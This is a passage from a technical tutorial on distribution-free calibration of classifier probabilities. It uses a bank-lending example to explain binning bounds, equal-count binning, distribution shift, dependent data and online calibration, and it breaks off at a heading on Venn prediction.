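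The effective support size M measures how varied the features are. It is roughly the number of different feature combinations needed to account for most applicants. With n applicants, the width of the intervals can shrink towards zero if M is much smaller than n², but not if M is much larger. The threshold is n² rather than n because it depends on the number of pairs of applicants with the same features. There are about n²/2 pairs in total, and if the M combinations are equally common, about n²/(2M) of them match.

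Matching pairs are useful because they distinguish the coin-flip world from the settled one. Suppose a model guesses that applicants with features x have a default probability of μ(x), and the bank finds two past applicants with these features and labels Y and Y′. The expected value of

(Y − μ(x))(Y′ − μ(x))

is the squared error of the guess, (π(x) − μ(x))². If the guess is 0.5 in the coin-flip world, the product is +0.25 or −0.25 with equal probability, so it averages 0. In the settled world, the two labels always agree and the product is always +0.25, which corresponds to an error of 0.5.

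Averaging over K pairs estimates the mean squared error to within about 1/√K. Since K is of order n²/M, this is about √M/n, and taking the square root gives an error of about M^(1/4)/√n. Lee and Barber prove that the shortest possible intervals shrink at this rate, up to constants that depend on α and on how noisy the labels are. For a bank with 10,000 past loans, this rate works out as follows.

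| Equally common combinations, M | Expected matching pairs | M^(1/4)/√n |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.10 |
| 1 million | 50 | 0.32 |
| 100 million | 0.5 | 1 |

In the second row, about 99% of new applicants have a combination that the bank has never seen, but the bank can still learn something about their individual probabilities. The matches occur at random, so the model's accuracy on them indicates its accuracy in general. The intervals are valid even if the model's guesses are bad, though bad guesses make them long.

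Whether this helps depends on how much the bank records. Twenty yes-or-no questions have about a million possible combinations of answers, and thirty have about a billion, which is ten times n². The effective support size may be much smaller, because most combinations are rare. Knowing exactly how common each combination is would not improve the lower bound, because the uncertainty is about the outcomes given the features.

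### Are the worst cases realistic?

One objection is that the settled world, where every applicant's default probability is 0 or 1, is unrealistic. Two applicants whose incomes differ by a dollar would have default probabilities of 0 and 1 for no reason. A lender who believes that similar people carry similar risks might see little point in guarding against such a world.

The lower bound applies to ordinary distributions as well as strange ones. The settled world appears in the proof because the guarantee has to cover it, but the intervals are long under every nonatomic distribution with noisy labels. Even if default risk rose smoothly with debt, a distribution-free procedure would have to give long intervals, because the data could not show that the curve was smooth.

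This reply is correct, but the critic can stop asking for validity under every distribution. If the bank assumes that π(x) is smooth or follows a particular formula, much shorter intervals become possible. If a logistic model with d features is correct, its average error is of order √(d/n). If the bank assumes only that π(x) cannot change faster than some fixed rate, a method that averages the nearest past cases has an error of order n^(−1/(2+d)). With ten features, halving that error takes about 4,000 times as much data.

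These intervals are guaranteed to be valid only if the smoothness assumption holds, and the bank cannot fully check it from the data. The bank also cannot avoid the assumption by using the data to choose how smooth the curve is. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that intervals valid for all curves above some minimum smoothness cannot be much shorter when the true curve is smoother than that minimum. As the minimum approaches zero, the intervals stop shrinking with more data.

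The critic's position also depends on how much irregularity one excludes. In the earlier example, asking about home ownership split a group with a 16% risk into owners at 6% and tenants at 26%. Differences this large could also go unnoticed in rare combinations of recorded features. Suppose the bank rules out the settled world but allows each applicant's probability to differ by up to 10 points from a smooth curve. Barber's argument still applies if we draw Z uniformly from the 20-point band around the curve. A 90% interval must contain a random point in the band at least 90% of the time, so even with unlimited data its average length must be at least 18 points, nine-tenths of the range the bank has not ruled out.

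Lee and Barber accept part of the objection, suggesting that in practice one may prefer a weaker guarantee for difficult distributions in exchange for more precise answers. *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods* (2023) describes a similar choice for prediction intervals as an "impossible triangle", a phrase it credits to Gibbs and colleagues. The three properties that can't all be achieved together are coverage for each individual, freedom from assumptions, and a finite-sample guarantee with intervals that approach the ideal ones as data accumulate.

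Prediction sets face the same obstacle if the bank wants 90% coverage for each applicant separately, rather than on average. If a combination of features has zero probability, changing the outcome for that combination alone would leave the bank's data unchanged, so a valid set must contain each of the labels 0 and 1 with probability at least 0.9. The set therefore contains at least 1.8 labels on average, even for an applicant whose true chance of default is 2%. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) proves a general version of this result for any distribution and any such combination.

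The remaining option is to change the target from π(x) to a weighted average of π over applicants similar to x, as Angelopoulos and colleagues do. The bank chooses in advance what counts as similar. To estimate the average, it keeps each past case with a probability proportional to its similarity to x, and takes the default rate among the kept cases. The resulting interval is valid for every distribution and shrinks as the number of kept cases grows, because many applicants contribute to each estimate. Binning is the special case in which two applicants count as similar if they are in the same bin, so the target is the bin's default rate.

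## The guarantee for binned probabilities

Many past loans share a bin, so the bank can estimate the bin's default rate by counting. A classical inequality bounds the error of this estimate for every distribution, and the bound depends on how many loans the bin contains. But the recalibrated model can give only as many different probabilities as there are bins. The impossibility results show that some such grouping is unavoidable.

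### Two ways to draw the bins

With fixed-width binning, the bank sets the bins before looking at any data.

1. Cut the range from 0 to 1 into B intervals of equal width, such as ten intervals of width 0.1.
2. Place each calibration case in the interval that contains its score.
3. Compute the fraction of cases in each bin that defaulted.
4. Give each new applicant the fraction for the bin that contains their score.

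Model scores tend to cluster, so some bins get few or no cases. In the running example, all 1,000 applicants fall into three of the ten bins. A bin with no calibration cases has no observed rate, so Angelopoulos and colleagues assign it a probability of 0.5.

Equal-count binning, which Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan proposed in 2001, avoids this problem. It is also called histogram binning or uniform-mass binning. The bank sorts the calibration cases by score and places the boundaries so that every bin contains the same number of cases. With 3,000 past loans and ten bins, the 300 lowest scores form the first bin, the next 300 form the second, and so on. The bins are therefore narrower where scores are closer together.

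### Bins fixed in advance

Suppose first that the bank fixes the bins before it sees the calibration data. For a given bin, let θ be the true default rate among applicants whose scores fall in it, N the number of calibration cases it contains, and θ̂ the fraction of those cases that defaulted.

Once we know which bin each case is in, the labels in this bin are N independent draws, each equal to 1 with probability θ. This is true even if the applicants in the bin have very different individual probabilities, because someone drawn at random from the bin defaults with the average probability. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the error of the observed rate:

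P(|θ̂ − θ| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2Nt²).

The proof takes a few lines. If Y is 0 or 1 with mean θ, then for any λ > 0 the average of e^(λ(Y − θ)) is at most e^(λ²/8). Since the labels are independent, we can multiply these averages across the N cases. Markov's inequality states that a positive quantity exceeds c times its average with probability at most 1/c. Applying it to the product gives

P(θ̂ − θ ≥ t) ≤ e^(Nλ²/8 − λNt).

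Choosing λ = 4t turns the right-hand side into e^(−2Nt²). The same bound holds for errors in the other direction, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2.

The bank wants every bin to be accurate at once, so it allows each of the B bins a failure probability of α/B. The chance that at least one bin fails is at most the sum of these, which is α. This step is known as a union bound. Solving 2e^(−2Nt²) = α/B for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − α, every bin satisfies

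|θ̂ − θ| ≤ √( log(2B/α) / (2N) ),

where log is the natural logarithm. This is a conditional calibration guarantee whose tolerance ε is the largest of these bounds. As with intervals that share a midpoint, bins with the same observed rate can merge without breaking the guarantee.

The bound grows slowly with the number of bins it covers, because B appears only inside the logarithm. With the same number of cases per bin and α = 0.1, the bound for ten bins is a third larger than the bound for one.

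The bank's model has only three possible scores, so the bank can treat each score as a bin. Suppose the calibration data are the 1,000 applicants from the earlier example, and the bank does not know the true rates. For α = 0.1, the bounds are as follows.

| Score | Cases | Observed default rate | Largest error (points) | Interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 600 | 2% | 5.8 | 0% to 7.8% |
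| 0.25 | 300 | 14.7% | 8.3 | 6.4% to 22.9% |
| 0.60 | 100 | 44% | 14.3 | 29.7% to 58.3% |

Lending is profitable when the default rate is below 20%. The intervals therefore support lending to the first group and turning down the last, but they don't settle whether to lend to the middle group. If the middle group's observed rate stayed at 14.7%, the bank would need about 720 loans in that group, or 2,400 in total, to bring the upper end of its interval below 20%.

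The proof needs independent labels because it multiplies averages across cases. In medical images, neighbouring pixels have dependent labels. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (Viti and Holler, 2026) extends binned guarantees to these images by replacing Hoeffding's inequality with one that accounts for the dependence.

### Shorter intervals when defaults are rare

Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound whatever the default rate. This bound is looser than necessary for low-risk bins, because labels vary less when nearly all of them are 0. A label with a 2% chance of being 1 has a variance of 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, compared with 0.25 for a fair coin flip.

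Gupta and colleagues use an empirical Bernstein inequality, which takes the variance into account. Let V = θ̂(1 − θ̂) be the variance of the observed labels in a bin. Their Theorem 4 states that, with probability at least 1 − α, every bin satisfies

|θ̂ − θ| ≤ √( 2V log(3B/α) / N ) + 3 log(3B/α) / N.

The first term shrinks as V approaches zero, which happens when the observed rate is close to 0 or 1. The second term does not depend on V, but it falls in proportion to 1/N, much faster than 1/√N. If nobody in a bin defaulted, only the second term remains.

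The table compares the two bounds for ten bins and α = 0.1, in percentage points.

| Cases in the bin | Hoeffding, any rate | Bernstein, 2% observed | Bernstein, 14% observed | Bernstein, 50% observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 9.4 | 8.4 | 12.5 | 15.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 3.2 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

In a bin with 10,000 cases and a 2% rate, the Bernstein bound is less than half as large as the Hoeffding bound. With 300 cases, it is slightly smaller at a 2% rate and clearly larger at 14%. The bank should choose between the two before it sees the labels, because picking the shorter interval afterwards uses up more of the allowed failure probability.

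Gupta and colleagues take the tolerance for the whole forecast from the bin with the fewest cases. This is correct for Hoeffding's bound, but with Bernstein's, another bin can have the largest bound. A bin with 300 cases and a 2% rate has a bound of 8.4 percentage points, while one with 400 cases and a 50% rate has a bound of 12.7. The tolerance must be the largest bound in any bin.

### Boundaries set by the same loans

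With equal-count binning, the calibration scores determine the bin boundaries, so the bins are no longer fixed in advance. The bank counts defaults among the same cases it used to set the boundaries, so those cases may not be a random sample of the bin. A case whose score serves as a boundary is not a random draw from the bin, because it always lies at the edge.

One solution is sample splitting. The bank uses some of its calibration cases only to place the boundaries and the others only to count defaults. The bins are then fixed in advance for the second group, so the earlier argument applies. But fewer cases remain for counting, and the boundaries divide them only roughly equally.

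Gupta and Ramdas calculated how many cases the existing guarantee for this method requires with ten bins, a tolerance of 0.1 and α = 0.1. Each bin needs about 300 cases for counting, and the second group must contain about 9,500 cases so that even the emptiest bin gets that many. Placing the boundaries reliably takes another 8,000, for a total of about 17,500. This total is optimistic because it assumes a constant of 100 in a lemma whose published proof needs at least 2,000. With a constant of 2,000, the boundaries alone would take about 166,000 cases.

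Gupta and Ramdas then prove that splitting is unnecessary. Suppose the bank has 3,000 calibration cases, all with different scores. It sorts them by score and uses the scores of the 300th, 600th, and so on up to the 2,700th as bin boundaries. It leaves these nine cases out when it counts defaults, so the first nine bins contain 299 cases each and the last contains 300.

Given the boundary scores, the remaining cases in each bin behave like fresh independent draws from that bin. To see why, let f be the density of the scores. The density of a sorted list s₁ < s₂ < … < sₙ is

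n! · f(s₁) · f(s₂) · … · f(sₙ).

1. Hold the nine boundary scores fixed. The remaining expression has one factor for each of the other scores, and the only constraint is that every score stays between its two boundaries.
2. The expression therefore splits into ten separate products, one for each bin, so the bins are independent of one another.
3. Within a bin, the product is, up to a constant, the density of a sorted list of independent draws from the scores between the two boundaries.
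4. The order of the cases does not affect the number of defaults, so the bank can treat them as unsorted independent draws. Their labels are then independent too, each equal to 1 with probability θ.

The same thing happens with heights. Suppose we learn that the median height in a random group of 101 people is exactly 170 cm. Then 50 of them are shorter, and their heights have the same distribution as those of 50 people drawn at random from everyone shorter than 170 cm.

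Every bin contains at least ⌊n/B⌋ − 1 cases for counting, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound therefore give a conditional calibration guarantee with

ε = √( log(2B/α) / (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)) ).

With n = 3,000, B = 10 and α = 0.1, the tolerance is √(5.30/598), or about 0.094. A bank that reports 15% for a bin can therefore give a range of about 6% to 24% for the true rate, with 90% confidence that the ranges for all ten bins are correct. Reducing the tolerance to 0.05 requires 1,060 cases for counting in each bin, or about 10,600 in total.

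Zadrozny and Elkan's original method also counts the boundary cases. This changes each observed rate by at most 1/⌊n/B⌋, which adds about 0.003 to the tolerance when n = 3,000.

The proof requires that no two scores be equal, but the bank can break ties by adding a tiny random number to each score, which preserves the guarantee. In the running example, 60% of applicants have a score of 0.05, so they would fill about six of the ten bins. They would then receive slightly different probabilities depending on the random number, although these probabilities all estimate the same 2% rate. A bank with such a model would do better to use one bin for each of its three scores.

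### The marginal version

If a marginal guarantee is enough, the bank does not need the union bound, because only the new applicant's bin matters. Whichever bin that is, its observed rate is outside the tolerance with probability at most α, so the same holds on average over all bins. Gupta and Ramdas obtain

ε = √( log(2/α) / (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)) ),

which is 0.071 for 3,000 cases and ten bins, compared with 0.094 for the conditional guarantee.

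Bins with the same observed rate could merge and break this guarantee, so Gupta and Ramdas add a tiny random number to each rate to keep them distinct.

The expected ECE has an even smaller bound, √(B/(2n)), which is 0.041 here. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this bound for bins fixed in advance, however unevenly the cases fall among them. A sparse bin may have a poor estimate, but few applicants receive it, so it adds little to the ECE. Gupta and Ramdas prove the same bound for equal-count bins set from the same data, up to a negligible term for the random adjustment.

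### Choosing the number of bins

The sharpness of a finer partition comes with a larger tolerance, as the table shows for the conditional guarantee with α = 0.1.

| Calibration cases | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins | 50 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.108 | 0.164 | 0.247 | 0.426 |
| 3,000 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.142 | 0.242 |
| 10,000 | 0.034 | 0.051 | 0.077 | 0.132 |
| 100,000 | 0.011 | 0.016 | 0.024 | 0.042 |

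With one bin, 150 cases are enough for a tolerance of 0.1, but every applicant gets the same forecast, the overall default rate. A bank with as many bins as cases would report 0 or 1 for everyone. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this overfitting because the forecasts match the calibration labels perfectly but do poorly on new cases.

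Using too few bins can be expensive. Suppose the bank puts applicants with scores of 0.25 and 0.60 in the same bin. Their combined default rate is 22%, so the bank rejects all 400 and earns 540 units, compared with 620 when it keeps the three scores separate.

Gupta and Ramdas recommend fixing α first, plotting the tolerance against the number of bins, and choosing a point by eye. They suggest 5 bins for 1,000 cases, 10 for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000, and acknowledge that the choice is subjective.

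Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, derive a rule by measuring both kinds of loss on the same scale. They start from the average squared difference between the probability an applicant receives and the true default rate at the applicant's score. This splits exactly into two parts:

- The calibration part is the average squared gap between the reported probability and the true rate among those who receive it. It grows roughly in proportion to B/n.
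- The sharpness part is the average squared difference between that rate and the rate at the applicant's own score. It measures what the bank loses by grouping different scores, and it falls roughly in proportion to 1/B².

The two are of similar size when B³ is about n, so the best number of bins grows like the cube root of n. That suggests about 14 bins for 3,000 cases and 22 for 10,000, though the exact number depends on the data. In simulations, Sun and colleagues found that the total error changed little near the best number of bins, so the bank does not need to find it exactly.

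This rule is not distribution-free. It assumes that the true default rate never falls as the score rises, and that it does not jump between neighbouring scores. If these assumptions fail, the bank loses sharpness, but the guarantee for the chosen number of bins still holds. The rule also minimises an average error, while the conditional guarantee covers the worst bin. With 3,000 cases and 14 bins, the guaranteed tolerance is 0.115. A bank that needs every bin to be accurate may find this too large.

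Binning discards differences between scores that Platt scaling keeps, but it can still perform nearly as well or better. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* proves that, with enough bins and data, equal-count binning does at least as well as the best increasing map from old scores to new ones, up to a small error. This holds under every proper loss, which is a penalty that a forecaster minimises on average by reporting the true probability. Platt scaling with a positive slope is one such increasing map.

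The bank can also choose the number of bins by cross-validation, testing each option on cases left out of the fit. It should do this on data other than the calibration data, because the guarantee assumes that the bins were chosen without using the calibration labels.

### A test on credit-card defaults

Gupta and Ramdas tested equal-count binning on CREDIT, a public dataset of 30,000 credit-card customers, some of whom defaulted. They used 10,000 records to train a logistic regression and another 5,000 to adjust its scores by Platt scaling. They randomly drew up to 10,000 calibration cases and 5,000 test cases from the remaining 15,000, and repeated the draw 100 times. They used ten bins throughout. The version with splitting used half of the calibration cases to place the bin boundaries.

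To compare the methods, they introduced the validity plot. For each tolerance ε, it shows the share of test cases whose reported probability is within ε of the default rate in their bin, as measured on the test data. In their illustration, the gaps in the ten bins are

0.0015, 0.002, 0.008, 0.016, 0.017, 0.019, 0.022, 0.029, 0.039 and 0.071.

The plot reaches 90% just before ε = 0.04, so the gap is at most 0.04 for nine cases in ten. Only the last bin has a larger gap. The plot does not show whether that bin's probability is too high or too low, or which applicants are in it.

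The table below gives the results for a marginal guarantee with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.1. Its last column shows how often the gap was within 0.05 with 1,000 calibration cases.

| Method | Cases required by the bound | Cases that sufficed | Share within 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With splitting | about 17,500 | 1,000 | 63% |
| Without splitting | about 1,500 | 500 | 79% |

Not splitting the data improves both the bound and the actual performance. Gupta and Ramdas say 1,500 cases are enough for the marginal guarantee, but their formula gives a tolerance of 0.1003 at that size, so the bank strictly needs 1,510. For the conditional guarantee, about 2,900 cases are enough if the bank counts the boundary cases, and 2,660 if it leaves them out.

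Distribution-free bounds must hold for the worst distribution, so some gap between theory and practice is normal. The gap was much smaller with more data. At 3,000 and 7,000 calibration cases, the theoretical curve for the version without splitting was close to the measured curve, and at 7,000 the theoretical curve was higher in places. Part of this agreement comes from noise. With 7,000 calibration cases, each reported probability is based on about 700 labels but is checked against only about 500 test cases. The errors in the test rates are therefore larger than the errors in the reported probabilities, and they make the method look worse than it is.

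In the same experiment, fixed-width binning and isotonic regression did well on the marginal criterion but failed the conditional one, because they produced some bins with few cases and large errors. Scaling-binning, which reports the average Platt-scaled score in each bin instead of the observed default rate, was among the best methods with 1,000 calibration cases. It uses what the underlying model learned from 15,000 training records, while the other methods estimate each rate from about 100 labels. With 7,000 cases, equal-count binning was better. Scaling-binning has no distribution-free guarantee, because the accuracy of its probabilities depends on how well the Platt curve fits.

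These results come from one dataset and one trained model. Gupta and Ramdas also drew the calibration and test cases at random from the same 15,000 records, so the exchangeability assumption held by design.

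## The conditions the binned guarantee needs, and what happens without them

In practice, the guarantee can fail when a bank calibrates on old loans and lends to new applicants, or when its analysts look at the labels before choosing the bins.

### Bins chosen after seeing the labels

In the proof, the scores and bins are fixed and only the labels are random. Equal-count binning meets this condition, and so does choosing the number of bins as Gupta and Ramdas suggest, because neither uses the labels.

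Suppose instead that the score is worthless and every applicant has a 25% chance of default. The bank sorts 1,000 past loans by score and cuts them into 20 groups of 50. An analyst who wants well-spread points on the calibration plot gives the group with the fewest defaults its own bin and pools the others. That group has about 7 defaults on average, so the bank reports a default probability of about 14% for its bin. The lowest of 20 groups has 7 or fewer defaults 60% of the time, compared with 4.5% for a group picked in advance.

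The calibration plot cannot show the error, because the reported and observed rates are both 14%. The bank lends to this bin because 14% is below its 20% limit. It expects to earn 0.30 units per loan but loses 0.25.

Sample splitting avoids this problem. Alternatively, the bank can widen the tolerance to account for the search. If the analyst could choose only among the twenty groups, the conditional guarantee for twenty bins covers whichever one they pick. Its tolerance is √(log(400)/100), or 24.5 points, which is more than the gap between 14% and 25%. The marginal guarantee doesn't help, because it averages over bins and the analyst has picked an unusual one.

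If the analyst can put bin boundaries at any of the calibration scores, the bound has to cover every run of consecutive scores in the sorted list. With 3,000 loans there are about 4.5 million such runs, but for bins with 299 counted cases the tolerance rises only from 0.094 to 0.175.

The scores must not depend on the calibration labels. If the model has memorised the loans the bank calibrates on, the bank reports rates near 0 or 1, whatever the next applicant's risk.

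### A changed mix of applicants

Suppose a bin holds two groups of borrowers in equal parts, one with a default rate of 0.2 and the other with a rate of 0.8. The bin's default rate is 0.5. The bank then advertises in a new region, and the first group grows to 90% of the bin. The bin's rate is now 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, although no individual borrower's probability of default has changed. Adding more old loans to the data would only give the bank a more precise estimate of the old rate, 0.5.

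Statisticians call this covariate shift: the distribution of the features changes, but π(x) does not. The repair is to weight each old case by how much more common its features have become. Let w(x) be the frequency of x among new applicants divided by its frequency among old ones. Here the weights are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Gupta and colleagues estimate the new rate in a bin by

(sum of w(Xᵢ)Yᵢ) / (sum of w(Xᵢ)),

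where both sums run over the calibration cases in the bin. If the bin has 50 old loans from each group, with 10 and 40 defaults, the estimate is (1.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40)/(1.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 50) = 26/100. Dividing by the sum of the weights also corrects for any change in the bin's share of applicants.

Their Theorem 7 assumes that the bank knows w exactly and that every weight lies between two positive numbers L and U. With equal-count bins and enough data, every bin's estimate is then within

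c · (U/L)² · √( B log(6B/α) / (2n) )

of the new rate, with probability at least 1 − α. The theorem does not give a value for the constant c. In the example, U/L = 9, so the squared factor is 81. With 3,000 loans, ten bins and α = 0.1, the square root is 0.103, and multiplying by 81 gives 8.4. This says nothing about a gap that cannot exceed 1. Even if c were 1, a tolerance of 0.1 would take 21 million loans.

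The estimator's error is typically much smaller than the bound. With 100 old loans in the bin, the typical error is about 5.2 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for 100 loans from the new mix. The factor of 81 comes from the proof, which allows for the worst weights in both the numerator and the denominator. The theorem therefore shows that calibration is possible as data accumulate, but it doesn't give the bank a usable tolerance.

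Banks rarely know the weights, but they can estimate them by comparing the features of old and new applicants, without waiting for any new loan to end. Gupta and colleagues prove that calibration still holds in the limit if the estimated weights converge to the true ones. That convergence needs assumptions about the distribution, so the method is no longer fully distribution-free.

They also ran a simulation with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. Its ECE on the shifted population was 0.023 before recalibration. Recalibrating on the old population raised it to 0.047 without weights and lowered it to 0.017 with estimated weights. The true weights range from 0 to 8, so they have no positive lower bound L, and Theorem 7 does not cover this simulation.

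Weighting fails if π(x) itself changes, as it may when a boom turns into a recession. A change in an unrecorded feature can have the same effect. If tenants go from half to 80% of the applicants with irregular income and low debts, the group's rate rises from 16% to 22%. A bank that doesn't ask about home ownership sees the same recorded features as before, so its weights stay the same and it needs new labels. A bank also needs new labels for any kind of applicant it has never lent to, because it has no old cases to weight.

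### A changed rate of defaults

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, study the opposite case, in which the frequency of each label changes but the distribution of features within each label does not. This assumption suits medical diagnosis, where diseases cause symptoms. In a pandemic, more people have the disease, but its symptoms are the same.

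Suppose the bank's overall default rate doubles from 10% to 20%, while defaulters and repayers each look as they did before. The weights now belong to the labels: 0.2/0.1 = 2 for defaults and 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 for repayments. By Bayes' rule, a bin with an old rate p has the new rate

2p / (2p + 0.89(1 − p)).

The middle group's rate rises from 14.7% to 27.9%, which takes it above the 20% limit.

The bank can estimate these weights without new labels. In the old data, 44% of defaulters and 6.2% of repayers had a score of 0.60. If 13.8% of new applicants have that score, up from 10%, the new default rate must be 20%, because 0.2 × 44% + 0.8 × 6.2% = 13.8%.

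Podkopaev and Ramdas show that the gap in the new population is at most 2κ times the old gap, plus a term for errors in the weights. Here κ is the largest weight divided by the smallest, which is 2.25 in this example. Prediction sets with a separate threshold for each label need no correction, because their coverage holds within each label.

### Cases that depend on one another

If a clerk copies every loan record ten times, the Hoeffding bound shrinks by a factor of about three, even though the copies add no information. Dependent cases cause a milder version of the same problem. When a town's main employer closes, many of its workers may default together, so fifty loans to those workers provide far less information than fifty unrelated loans.

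Prediction sets need only exchangeability, but the binned guarantee needs a stronger assumption. In the example of exchangeable loans whose economy depends on a coin toss, suppose the default rate is 5% in good times and 25% in bad. The observed rate in a large sample will be near 5% or 25%, never near the average of 15%. The bound then applies only to the economy that produced the loans.

For medical images, where the cases are pixels and the label might be whether a pixel shows a tumour, Viti and Holler replace independence with a measure of how far one label's influence reaches:

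1. Put the pixels in a bin in some order.
2. For each pixel i and each later pixel j, find how much the probability that j has label 1 changes when the label of i switches from 0 to 1, with all labels before i held fixed. Take the largest change over all possible earlier labels.
3. Add these changes over all later pixels, plus 1 for the pixel itself. The total Rᵢ is 1 if the labels are independent and grows with the dependence.

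Their bound on the error of the observed rate depends on the Rᵢ and on how variable each label is. If every Rᵢ equals R and the labels are as variable as fair coin flips, then for small errors ε it is approximately

2e^(−2Nε²/R²).

This is Hoeffding's bound with N/R² cases instead of N. With R = 50, a bin of 300,000 pixels would count as 120 independent cases.

The exact Rᵢ are unknown, so Viti and Holler train a small neural network to estimate them from the calibration images, which makes their guarantee approximate. In tests on nine image datasets, the measured errors were consistent with the estimated bound, but the bound for independent pixels was too optimistic. Binning was the only method they tested that kept the error in every bin below 0.1 with more than 90% probability.

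The proof also assumes that once we know a pixel's own bin, its neighbours' bins give no further information about its label. Viti and Holler found this roughly true for pet photographs but doubtful for breast ultrasound images, possibly because small tumours make the surrounding pixels more informative.

### Stopping when the numbers look right

The sample size must not depend on the results either. A bank might check a bin after each batch of loans and stop collecting once the interval falls below 20%. Each interval is valid on its own, but if the bank checks an ordinary 95% interval after each of 20 equal batches, at least one of them misses the true rate about 25% of the time.

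Gupta and colleagues' Theorem 6 gives intervals that hold for every sample size at once, provided the bins are fixed in advance. For each bin, V adds up the squared differences between each label and the average of the labels before it, and is set to 1 if the total is smaller. With probability at least 1 − α, in every bin and at every moment,

|θ̂ − θ| ≤ ( 7√(V log(1 + log V)) + 5.3 log(6.3B/α) ) / N.

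The bank can therefore look as often as it likes and stop at any time. The proof divides the stream into stretches, each ending when V has grown by a factor of e, about 2.7. It gives the k-th stretch a share of α proportional to 1/k^1.4, so the shares have a finite sum. A bin whose total is V is in roughly stretch log V, which is why the bound contains a logarithm of a logarithm.

The published proof drops a factor of V from one term inside a square root. The stated bound still holds for ordinary values of α, but it is wider than it needs to be. Restoring the factor and keeping the constants separate gives

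(1.46√(Vℓ) + 3.76ℓ) / N, where ℓ = 1.4 log(1 + log V) + log(6.3B/α).

The table compares the bounds, in percentage points, for ten bins, α = 0.1 and an observed rate of 14%.

| Cases in the bin | Bernstein, size fixed in advance | Any stopping time, as published | Any stopping time, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 12.5 | 28.7 | 19.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.4 | 13.6 | 8.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.3 | 3.9 | 1.9 |

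Gupta and colleagues describe the loss from not fixing the sample size as small. That is fair for the corrected bound, which is about 50% wider than the fixed-sample bound, but the published version is two to three times as wide.

### More than two outcomes

With several possible labels, the bank must decide which probability to calibrate. A model usually outputs its most likely class and a confidence, such as "disease D, 60%". A common standard, confidence calibration, requires, for example, that the predicted class is right in 60% of all cases with 60% confidence.

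*Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) shows that a confidence-calibrated model can still give patients misleading probabilities. Suppose half the patients are given the prediction "disease 1, 60%" and the other half "disease 2, 60%". The first diagnosis is correct 20% of the time and the second is always correct. Across all patients, 60% of the diagnoses are correct, so the model is confidence calibrated, but the stated probability is off by 40 points in each group.

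They propose top-label calibration instead, which requires predictions to be correct at the stated rate among cases with the same confidence and the same predicted class. To achieve it, they split the calibration data by predicted class and bin each part separately. Each part is then a yes-or-no problem, so the distribution-free guarantees for such problems apply. With at least k cases in every bin, the expected ECE is at most √(1/(2k)).

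However, this method spreads the data over many more bins. Gupta and Ramdas tested it on two sets of small photographs, with 5,000 calibration images each. With 10 classes, it reduced the top-label ECE of all four neural networks from between 0.023 and 0.029 to about 0.02. With 100 classes, it raised the error of all four from between 0.10 and 0.13 to between 0.13 and 0.15. The 100-class set has only about 50 calibration images per class, or about three per bin with 15 bins.

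Calibrating the whole list of class probabilities at once is harder still. Even if every probability were a multiple of 0.1, there would be 1,001 possible lists for five classes and 92,378 for ten, and each would need its own calibration cases.

### Sequences with no distribution

All these repairs assume the cases come from some distribution. Foster and Vohra (1998) drop that assumption in *Asymptotic Calibration*. In their setting, a forecaster states a probability of rain each day, and an opponent who wants the forecasts to fail decides whether it rains.

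If a forecaster follows a fixed rule, an opponent who chooses the weather can keep the forecasts far from the observed frequencies. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) explains that the opponent can make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, which creates a gap of at least 50 points. The forecaster can instead draw each forecast at random, for example 30% or 60% with equal probability. If the opponent must choose the weather before seeing the draw, Foster and Vohra prove that the forecaster can bring the forecasts and the observed frequencies arbitrarily close together, whatever the sequence.

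To see why, suppose the game lasts a fixed number of days and forecasts are whole percentages. A forecaster who knew the opponent's strategy, including any randomness in it, could work out each day's chance of rain and announce it to the nearest percent. Over many days these forecasts would be nearly calibrated. By the minimax theorem, a player who may randomise in a finite game like this can do as well without knowing the opponent's strategy as they could knowing it. So some randomised way of forecasting is nearly calibrated against every opponent. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, prove that the best possible error after T days is in general of order 1/√T.

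Foster and Vohra's result differs from the binned guarantee, under which a reported 15% is close to the default rate among future applicants in the bin. Their setting has no such rate, because nothing links tomorrow's outcome to yesterday's. The result guarantees only that the forecaster's record will look calibrated in hindsight, and the probability in that guarantee is over the forecaster's own random draws. The method also needs each outcome as it goes along, whereas a bank may wait years to learn whether a loan is repaid.

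A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the weather. Foster and Hart (2023) conclude in *Calibeating* that calibration alone cannot identify expertise. They recommend the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, which also rewards forecasts that separate rainy days from dry ones. In Dawid's example of rain every other day, a constant forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, while a forecaster who gets each day right scores 0.

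## Venn and Venn–Abers prediction

The guarantee for binned probabilities allows a gap of up to ε and a chance α that the gap is larger. A method needs neither allowance, even with only nine past cases, if it may output two probabilities, one that applies if the new applicant repays and one that applies if the applicant defaults. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced this idea in 2003 as Venn prediction. In *Venn-Abers Predictors*, Vovk and Petej (2014) gave it a short proof and combined it with a popular way of recalibrating models.

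### Two probabilities from nine past cases

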